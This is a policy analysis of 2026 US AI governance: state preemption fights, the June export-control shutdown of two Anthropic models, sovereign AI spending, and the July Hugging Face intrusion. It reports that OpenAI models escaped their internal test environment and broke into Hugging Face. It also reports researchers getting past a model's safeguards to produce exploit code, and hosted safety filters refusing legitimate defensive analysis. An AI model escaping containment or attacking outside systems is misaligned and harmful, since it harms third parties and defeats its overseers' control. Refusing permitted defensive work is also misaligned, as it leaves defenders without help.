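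MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. But the Commerce Department missed its deadline for naming the onerous laws, and state AI legislation kept increasing nationwide, with sponsors in both parties.

The first court fight was over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that it was the only state law the order singled out. xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race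 or sex but exempted some efforts to increase diversity. A victory on those grounds would have posed little threat to SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk.

On April 27, the court granted a joint request to pause enforcement, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that mainly requires companies to give people notice, so the court never had to decide the case. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

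The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning a case. It is unclear how much its lawsuit contributed, since Polis had expressed doubts about the act when he signed it in 2024 and legislators had already postponed it.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement saying that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Critics replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed it as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

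### From a three-year ban to a federal floor

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them.

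The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would preempt some others, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft's text drew no such distinction. Either way, the states would have lost the power to write stricter rules, which would have made rule-making more concentrated. Enforcement would have remained dispersed because state attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules, which Trahan's office presented as a safeguard "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure".

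A commission of House Democrats opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Brad Carson, head of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. On the right, Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that it would do more harm than good as written.

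Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, just after the Hugging Face intrusion became public. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, cited the intrusion as a reason for the bill. But most of the bill's ideas came from the June draft, so this is another case of a solution that was ready before the event.

The revised bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office mentions no expiry date for this preemption, whereas the June draft's would have ended after three years. States would therefore have lost fewer powers than under that draft, but perhaps permanently.

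The bill would also give the secretary of commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could challenge the order in court, and Congress would receive a copy. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That would concentrate the power in one office but also limit a president's ability to stretch older laws to do the same thing.

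On November 19, after the midterms, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. If the federal law gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, a state could keep a 24-hour deadline but not a 15-day one. But if a state required faster reports and covered fewer kinds of incident, someone would have to decide whether its law was stricter overall.

| Proposal | What states would lose | Outcome by late November 2026 |
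|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models for three years | Sponsors replaced it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers in three areas | Not passed |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal law | Planned for the new Congress |

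Each proposal would take less power from the states than the one before, except that the FRONTIER Act may not expire. If the trend continues, a federal law could add a rule-maker without removing the existing ones.

### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

From January 2027, the United States will have divided government, with different parties holding the presidency and Congress. Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for* (Franzen, 2026). The table shows what Democrats could do with their 56 Senate seats and 259 House seats if every member votes and no Democrat defects.

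| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 of 176 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 of 44 |

Four Republican senators may not be hard to find, but overriding a veto would take a quarter of the party's senators and more than a sixth of its House members, all openly defying their own president. Democrats can block bills much more easily than they can pass them over a veto. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) concludes that the election upended Republican plans to preempt state AI and privacy laws, since Democratic leaders will now decide which bills get a vote. Existing state laws are therefore safer than before, even if Congress passes nothing.

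Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the defense bill. A president who vetoed it would also hold up military programs. In December 2020, Trump vetoed the defense bill partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet platforms from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto by large margins, the only time it did so in his first term. But most members already supported that bill. If Democrats added strict AI rules, enough Republicans might oppose the bill to block it, and negotiators often drop disputed clauses to save the rest.

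A spending bill could protect the state laws more directly. Since 2014, Congress has repeatedly barred the Justice Department from using its budget to interfere with states' medical marijuana laws, although marijuana remains illegal under federal law. A similar clause could stop the department from suing states over AI. Congress would have to renew the clause regularly, but it would not have to agree on any rules for AI. Tax and spending bills that need only a simple majority in the Senate are less useful for regulation, because Senate rules exclude clauses whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. The president can also veto these bills.

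### Steep odds or a crisis that breaks the deadlock

Observers disagreed in November about the odds of AI legislation. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, says any legislation faces "steep odds" while Trump is president, because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. But the report also quotes Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, as saying that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate." Mills thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

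Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, goes further and expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, even without a new crisis. Hashim argues that Republicans will be more willing to break with Trump after their election defeat, that AI companies will soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president after 2028, and that Trump may then sign a bill he would have rejected a year earlier. All three are guesses made the day after the election.

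In ordinary times, Congress seems unlikely to pass a federal AI law. The 2022 privacy bill failed despite almost unanimous support in committee and no opposition from a hostile president. A crisis could supply the missing Republican votes, and a bill with bipartisan sponsors is already written. But a crisis would not settle whether states may go further than the federal law, and members who had been arguing about that for two years would probably keep arguing. They might agree on a federal minimum that states could exceed, because Democrats would not have to give up California's law, but companies would get less of the uniformity they want.

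Trump could sign a bill and take credit for it if the incident involved a company with no close ties to the White House. He would have more reason to resist a bill if federal officials had cleared the model. State officials could act in either case.

Mills's scenario also counts against dispersal. A crisis severe enough to break the deadlock in Congress could produce the emergency power that the FRONTIER Act describes, while a smaller incident would leave regulation to the states. So a moderately serious incident might disperse control over rules more than a catastrophe would.

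### Whether a patchwork disperses power

A state patchwork, meaning differing state laws on a matter for which there is no single federal law, disperses control less than it appears to if companies follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. Political scientists call this the California effect, after the state's car exhaust standards. In 2019, for example, Microsoft said it would extend the main rights in California's privacy act to customers throughout the United States, which gave people in states such as Texas privacy rights written by California's legislators.

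Whether state laws disperse control over AI depends on whether a company can treat states differently. In 2018, Google offered an app feature that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings, but not in Illinois or Texas, which both regulate face scans. Illinois's law affected only what people could do in Illinois. Rules on how people use AI, such as a limit on automated hiring, can often work this way, so they spread control among the states.

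State rules on building frontier models mostly cannot be confined to one state, because labs do not train separate models for each state, and a safety plan or an audit covers the same model wherever people use it. Three states could therefore set the rules for the whole country. California supplied the basic requirements, New York a shorter deadline and Illinois an audit requirement. If we give these equal weight, the effective number of state rule-makers is 3, although all fifty legislatures are free to act, and a fourth state would count only if it required something new.

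State laws would still divide control over AI among more decision-makers than if a single government or the labs alone set the rules. This division is less stable than it looks, because a company that disliked a state's rules could threaten to withhold its products there. California can probably resist such a threat because it has a very large market and several leading labs are headquartered there, but a small state with the same law might have to back down.

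A count of state laws also leaves out who drafted them. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the privacy bill that became Virginia's law. Many later states copied Virginia's approach rather than California's, so Amazon helped shape privacy law in many other states.

Enforcement is more dispersed than rule-writing, because each attorney general can decide separately whether to bring a case. Texas passed its law on face scans and fingerprints in 2009 but did not sue anyone under it until 2022, when Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion. The Republican attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 could likewise use consumer protection laws that long predate concerns about AI. To take this power away, Congress would have to preempt those general laws as well, but both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act explicitly leave them in place.

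## The June 2026 model shutdown and the demand for sovereign AI

In June 2026, while states and Washington were arguing over who may regulate AI companies, the federal executive ordered two AI models withdrawn from users around the world. The order took effect within hours, without a vote in Congress. It concentrated control in a single department, but it also gave other governments a reason to want AI they could run themselves. Their spending since then is better evidence of whether control over AI is dispersing than their speeches are.

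### From the order to its withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to do some of the work its safeguards were meant to block. It identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

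Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

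The government feared that people who got around the safeguards could use the model for cyberattacks. An unnamed White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours begging the company to work with them and turned to export controls as a last resort. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* mentions a second worry, that unauthorized people had reportedly gained access to restricted models.

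Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its less capable Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. If they were right, the order blocked only one of many ways to get the same help. Washington could not switch off Kimi because it is an open-weight model.

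The department lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners" but kept Fable 5 blocked (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On June 30 it withdrew the order, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

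Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about misuse, and significant compute for testing and research. Some of this continued work begun nearly two years earlier. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic would coordinate with the government on future models and confine Mythos 5 to approved US organizations. The ban lasted 18 days and left the government with somewhat more influence over the company, a small example of the ratchet effect.

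### A letter to one company

Export controls usually apply to published lists of goods, software and technologies that companies need a license to send abroad. With an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs a license for particular exports, without first publishing a rule. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so such a letter can require a company to get a license before sharing that technology with a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

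The law firm Mayer Brown examined the letter's legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Like the officials who used the railroad clause of 1916, Lutnick used existing powers. He relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and cited a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

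The firm found that several parts of this were new. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using software on a distant server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill pending in Congress would give the department authority over such remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it had none. A regulation aimed at a few countries also became the basis for a license requirement covering every foreigner.

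Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order so soon that a court may never decide whether it was lawful. The dispute over Colorado's AI Act similarly ended without a ruling when the state rewrote the law. If no court rules on the order, the next commerce secretary could send a similar letter whose legality would be just as uncertain.

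The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require published criteria for such orders, a written finding of broad and ongoing harm, and notice to congressional committees within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. Anthropic could have contested the written finding, though the 30-day limit would not have shortened the June ban.

### The request to OpenAI

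OpenAI ran into the same concern before releasing its next model, GPT-5.6. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit the model to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 26, about 20 government-approved companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI agreed to the limits but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them.

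After more government testing, OpenAI announced a general release for July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed this, saying companies alone decide when to release a model and that no permission "is required or granted". An executive order of June 2 had ruled out mandatory licensing, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's best models offline, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

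The two cases support the argument that emergencies favor the executive, since it acted within hours in one and before the launch in the other. They are weaker evidence that the executive's control lasts, because both models reached the general public within about two weeks of these restrictions on GPT-5.6, and Anthropic and OpenAI remained in charge of building their next models.

### What allies said

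Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody for the shutdown but said it would be wrong not to learn from it and "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reported that Carney, a former central banker, compared dependence on a few models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis.

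The European Commission was studying the practical effects on European users, and a spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The German member of the European Parliament Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool compute with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. The former British security minister Tom Tugendhat criticized his country for putting safety rules ahead of building its own AI capacity. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected these reactions within four days of the order. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic, according to *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026).

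*US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) reports that the shutdown also revived the debate over sovereign AI in India. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the restrictions helped AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia, because Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did.

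Some accounts exaggerated the damage. According to European Cloud (2026), the security company ESET said that critical systems across Europe had stopped overnight. But Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, and customers could go back to an older Claude model. The systems most likely to have been disrupted were those that switch automatically to the newest model, a risk that the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A cutoff of every US model after several years of heavy use would be far more serious.

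Withdrawing a digital service for political reasons was not new either. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an executive order, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services under US sanctions.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers the fear overblown. Reiners argues that officials reacted hastily to a reported security problem with the only tool they had, and that a White House that wanted to coerce allies could do so in ways that hurt American companies less. That is a reasonable reading of the government's motives, but a hospital abroad loses the model whether or not anybody meant to harm it.

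European officials tried to get a promise that they wouldn't be cut off again. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. Roberto Viola, the EU's senior digital official, went to Washington for the signing and asked for guaranteed access to advanced chips and models. Reiners reports that he came home without even an informal assurance. Within weeks of the shutdown, the EU had tied itself more closely to the American supply chain and still had no protection against another cutoff.

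### What they funded and bought

Europe's largest plans came before the shutdown. On June 3, nine days before the order, the European Commission published proposals to make the EU less dependent on foreign technology. It aimed for about €422 billion of investment over ten years but did not settle where the money would come from. Under the proposals, only around 10 percent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who founded an industry initiative for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and blamed American pressure.

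The main spending program since then funds AI gigafactories, which are large computing centers for training and running AI models. On July 30, the EU invited bids for up to seven of them. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports up to €10 billion in public funding, with at least €20 billion more expected from private investors. The EU could provide up to €500 million each for four sites and up to €1 billion each for three larger ones, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. The EU's share would therefore be at most €5 billion, leaving member states to provide about half of the public money.

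This program was planned before the shutdown. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised the gigafactories at a summit the year before. The order may have made the spending easier to defend, but bids were not due until November 12, and the EU expects to choose the winners around the start of 2027. The sites would have to open within 18 months of signing.

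The sum is also small by American standards. A common industry estimate puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI data center capacity at about $50 billion, including the chips. At that price, €30 billion (about $34 billion) would buy roughly 0.7 gigawatts across all seven sites, about 1 percent of what SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2028. Much of the American capacity will serve customers rather than train frontier models, but the gigafactories would still do little to change Europe's share of the world's compute.

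European Cloud reports that in July the ifo Institute, a German economic research body, surveyed 5,600 German firms. It found that 88 percent used US cloud services, software or AI, and 31 percent described themselves as strongly dependent on American providers. A single survey cannot show whether firms had started to leave American providers. If ifo repeated the survey in 2027, a clear fall in these figures would support the view that the shutdown dispersed control.

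The evidence so far suggests that firms more often added suppliers than replaced them. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens, Renault and Orange all use models from Europe, the United States and China. Most of these arrangements probably existed before June. The software company SAP wrote that month that fully local infrastructure might not be feasible or desirable. European customers had reacted similarly to the Snowden disclosures.

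European AI developers were already growing quickly before the shutdown. Mistral, a French company and the EU's best-known AI lab, had reached annualized revenue of $400 million by January 2026, twenty times as much as a year earlier, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. Strong sales later in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that customers were reacting to the shutdown, unless sales grew faster than before.

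### What sovereign AI requires

Sovereign AI requires chips, data centers, models, skilled staff and legal authority over all of them. Hardly any country has all five. In a crisis, the dependence that matters most is the kind a foreign government can exploit immediately.

| Layer | Where dependence remains | How soon a cutoff hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, a US company, has about 80 to 90 percent of the advanced AI chip market | Over several years, as installed chips age |
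| Data centers | The EU relies on foreign companies for 70 percent of its cloud computing | At once, if a foreign company runs the site |
| Models | The best models are American, and the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese | At once if a foreign company hosts the model, over months if the country has a copy |
| Staff | US labs can outbid most national projects for researchers | Gradually, as people leave |
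| Law | US orders bind American companies wherever their servers are | At once |

Chips are the hardest layer to replace but not the most urgent. If Washington stopped sales to Europe tomorrow, the chips already in European data centers would keep working, which would give governments time to negotiate that Fable 5's users didn't have. The gigafactories would add to those installed chips and to that extent improve Europe's position, even if the chips came from US companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply them, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

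Some products sold as sovereign don't solve the legal problem. In May the French defense company Thales agreed to build a "sovereign cloud in Germany" with Google. A German site managed by Thales could protect customers from some American demands, but Google would still supply the technology and have to obey US export law. Staffing can also be a weakness. According to Sacra, Germany's Aleph Alpha stopped building its own large models and moved into consulting after it failed to keep up.

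### Canada's two billion dollars

Canada, a mid-sized country, set aside C$2 billion for AI compute in its 2024 budget. It later allocated up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to attract private data centers, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. The first large award, up to C$240 million, went to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses.

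Cohere gives Canada its own AI models and skilled workforce. But it turned to CoreWeave, an American company, to run the data center, and the chips come from Nvidia. A US government order to CoreWeave could therefore interrupt a model that Canadians built on Canadian soil, partly with public money. The public supercomputers would avoid that problem, though they would also use American chips.

At $50 billion per gigawatt, the whole C$2 billion would buy less than 30 megawatts, a tiny fraction of what the leading labs use. That could support research, government services and modest models, but not a Canadian rival to Fable 5.

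Canada's dependence also looks greater when we count countries instead of companies. The Canadian bank RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2026) estimates that three US firms receive around 85 percent of Canada's spending on cloud infrastructure. If those three have equal shares and many small firms split the rest, the effective number of suppliers is about 4.2. The effective number of supplier countries is at most 1.4, because the United States has 85 percent.

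Diversifying suppliers, as Carney advised, protects customers if one company fails, but it protects them from an American export order only if some of the suppliers are outside the United States. A Canadian firm that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI on June 13 would have found two weeks later that OpenAI's best new model was also available only to a short list of approved companies.

### Who gains control from a sovereign project

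Critics can argue that sovereign AI merely moves control from foreign companies to the national government and the firms it favors. Officials decide which companies get public money, and a company that depends on public contracts has reason to do what those officials want. National models could also bring the same surveillance risk as data localization.

Canada's award to Cohere and the EU's plan to pick seven consortia both fit part of this description. The critics have less evidence that such projects exclude anyone. Zach Meyers, of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, told Raconteur that the EU's proposed cloud law directly affects only public-sector purchases, and that foreign providers could still win nearly all of those if they protected European interests. Caffarra complained that the rules favor European firms too little.

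Supporters also reply that public projects can spread access more widely than the market does. The EU has promised gigafactory computing time to start-ups, universities and public bodies, most of which could not build their own data centers. Eighteen countries have joined the purchasing agreement, so no single government will decide who gets computing time. Supporters of buying European accept that local products may be worse or more expensive at first, but expect steady demand to make them competitive.

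Each side may be right about some countries. A national project disperses control if people can use it alongside foreign models, but concentrates control at home if the government blocks the alternatives. So democracies that add a domestic supplier and authoritarian governments that force people to use one could both present their programs as a response to the June shutdown.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe needs to match the American labs. She suggests smaller, more efficient models that run in smaller data centers, along with alliances between like-minded countries. Cheaper models would also let cities, hospitals and universities run their own, so the national government's choice of whom to fund would matter less. But their users would not have the best available AI, and the firms Raconteur describes mostly choose suppliers on performance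 and price.

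## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and who gained from it

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their internal test environment and broke into the open-model site Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. Over the next ten weeks, state officials, members of Congress, other technology companies and the White House responded, and many used the intrusion to argue for something they already wanted.

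### Letters and a subpoena

In their August 3 letter to OpenAI, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) released, the fifteen Republican attorneys general asked the company to preserve records, stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could run one safely, and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws.

One of them, Steve Marshall of Alabama, went further on August 24 and announced a subpoena, a demand for documents that a court can enforce (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Marshall is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's existing Deceptive Trade Practices Act, so he needed no new AI law. A subpoena only begins an investigation, and it does not restrict how OpenAI tests its models.

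House subcommittee leaders from both parties wanted a briefing. In a letter released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they pointed out that a model's safety filters can fail to stop misuse and can also keep defenders from using it to investigate an attack.

On August 10, Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter with 23 numbered questions and asked it to publish its logs of the incident. They also called for hearings, a full investigation and federal safety rules (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied on August 31 without releasing the logs. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and set a new deadline of September 15. Among other things, OpenAI had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission.

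Casar's party was in the minority, so the 29 members of Congress could not compel an answer, at least until Democrats take over the House committees in January. One state attorney general could demand the same information.

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, by the law professor Klonick (2026), explains that the bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build the means to shut down or slow their systems. Companies could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The sponsors had probably prepared the bill before they knew of the intrusion, since one day is little time to write one.

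Klonick thinks a kill switch addresses the wrong problem. OpenAI described models so capable that they forced their way out, and Klonick considers that account half an apology and half an advertisement. Klonick thinks the evidence shows an ordinary company that cut corners, and therefore wants Congress to require incident reports, outside audits of test environments, and compensation for anyone harmed. Most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover models that a lab uses only internally, which is how OpenAI was using these models in July.

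### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff first tried to use closed frontier models, accessed over the internet, to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff then downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. This let them do in hours what would usually take days, without sending any of the attack data outside the company.

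By Hugging Face's own account, an alert system built on language models detected the intrusion, and the open model GLM-5.2 then helped staff work out what the attacker had done. GLM-5.2 made the investigation much faster, but there is no sign that the intrusion would have gone unnoticed without it. People soon exaggerated its role. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, wrote that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese model. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

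Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted security teams access to its models. This may help Hugging Face in its next emergency, but OpenAI decides who belongs to the program.

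Policy experts disagreed about what governments should learn from this. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Kahn and Forlini that the United States should support open models good enough to compete with Chinese ones, so that American companies would not have to depend on China in an emergency. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models instead, and said that if they did, they would be obliged to help defend the organizations that had lost these tools.

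### The open-weight letter and the alliance

On July 24, three days after OpenAI's admission, dozens of companies published a letter asking the US government not to prohibit open weights. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270 signatories. The signatories make the familiar arguments that open weights avoid single points of failure and let many more people look for flaws. They concede that nobody can recall published weights. They want the government to expand access to compute for startups and researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

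The letter does not mention the intrusion. Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the letter as a response to reports that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Many of the companies would therefore probably have signed it even if OpenAI's models had stayed in their test environment.

Nvidia tied its own campaign to the intrusion. On July 27 it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops open tools for defending computer systems. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 120 founding partners, including Microsoft, Amazon, Hugging Face and several large security firms. Nvidia cites Hugging Face's trouble with closed models to argue that lawmakers should treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the open-weight letter but are not among the partners.

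Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position. The table applies this idea to some of the companies involved.

| Companies | How they earn money from AI | What open weights could mean for them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD | Selling chips | More models to run, so more demand for chips |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Renting out compute, among other services | Customers who run open models on rented servers |
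| Uber, Zoom | Using AI in their own products | Lower prices and a choice of suppliers |
| OpenAI, Google | Mostly closed models | Cheaper competition, though both signed the letter |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Cheaper competition, and it did not sign |

OpenAI and Google are the clearest exceptions to this pattern. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the leading AI companies' support was genuine. Signing required little of them, because the letter asks the government to act but does not commit any signatory to publishing a model. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a more concrete promise. According to Nvidia, it plans to publish the weights of its Grok models.

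Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend, so we shouldn't treat 270 signatures as 270 independent judgments about safety. Their interests don't make their arguments wrong, though. Hugging Face did need a model it could run itself, whatever Nvidia gains from saying so.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic had not signed the letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. In a reply Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated such a ban. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would shield US labs from competition without stopping criminals, who could still download the weights.

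Amodei proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale, and requiring safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Perrigo understood the last measure as a call for government testing. Amodei also wrote that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

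The main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories argue that with wide access, many people will find and fix flaws. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine campaign takes years. The Hugging Face case can't settle this because it involved only one defender, whose problem was with software.

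Mandatory testing would still concentrate some control over open weights. If a very capable open model failed the test, the tester could stop its developer from publishing the weights, even though open models in general remained legal. The extent of the tester's control would depend on the capability threshold. A high threshold might affect only a few models a year, while a low one could also cover models from startups and universities, which Amodei says should be exempt.

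According to Fortune (2026), Amodei conceded in August that AI tends to concentrate power, but he blamed the rising returns to computing power rather than regulation. He argued that open weights merely shift power to those with the most chips, and that good rules could limit the labs' power and still leave room for open models. Amodei heads one of those labs, Anthropic, so he has an interest in which rules Congress chooses, but limits on the labs would restrict Anthropic too.

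### Federal testing and the September accord

The federal government had begun planning tests before the intrusion. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order inviting labs to give the government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before release. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the models' hacking abilities and to decide which models it should cover.

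Trump had canceled a stricter version of the order less than two weeks earlier. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that some people involved had wanted mandatory testing. David Sacks, the White House adviser, secured the voluntary system and the short testing window. Sacks and another official also pushed for the clause that ruled out mandatory licensing.

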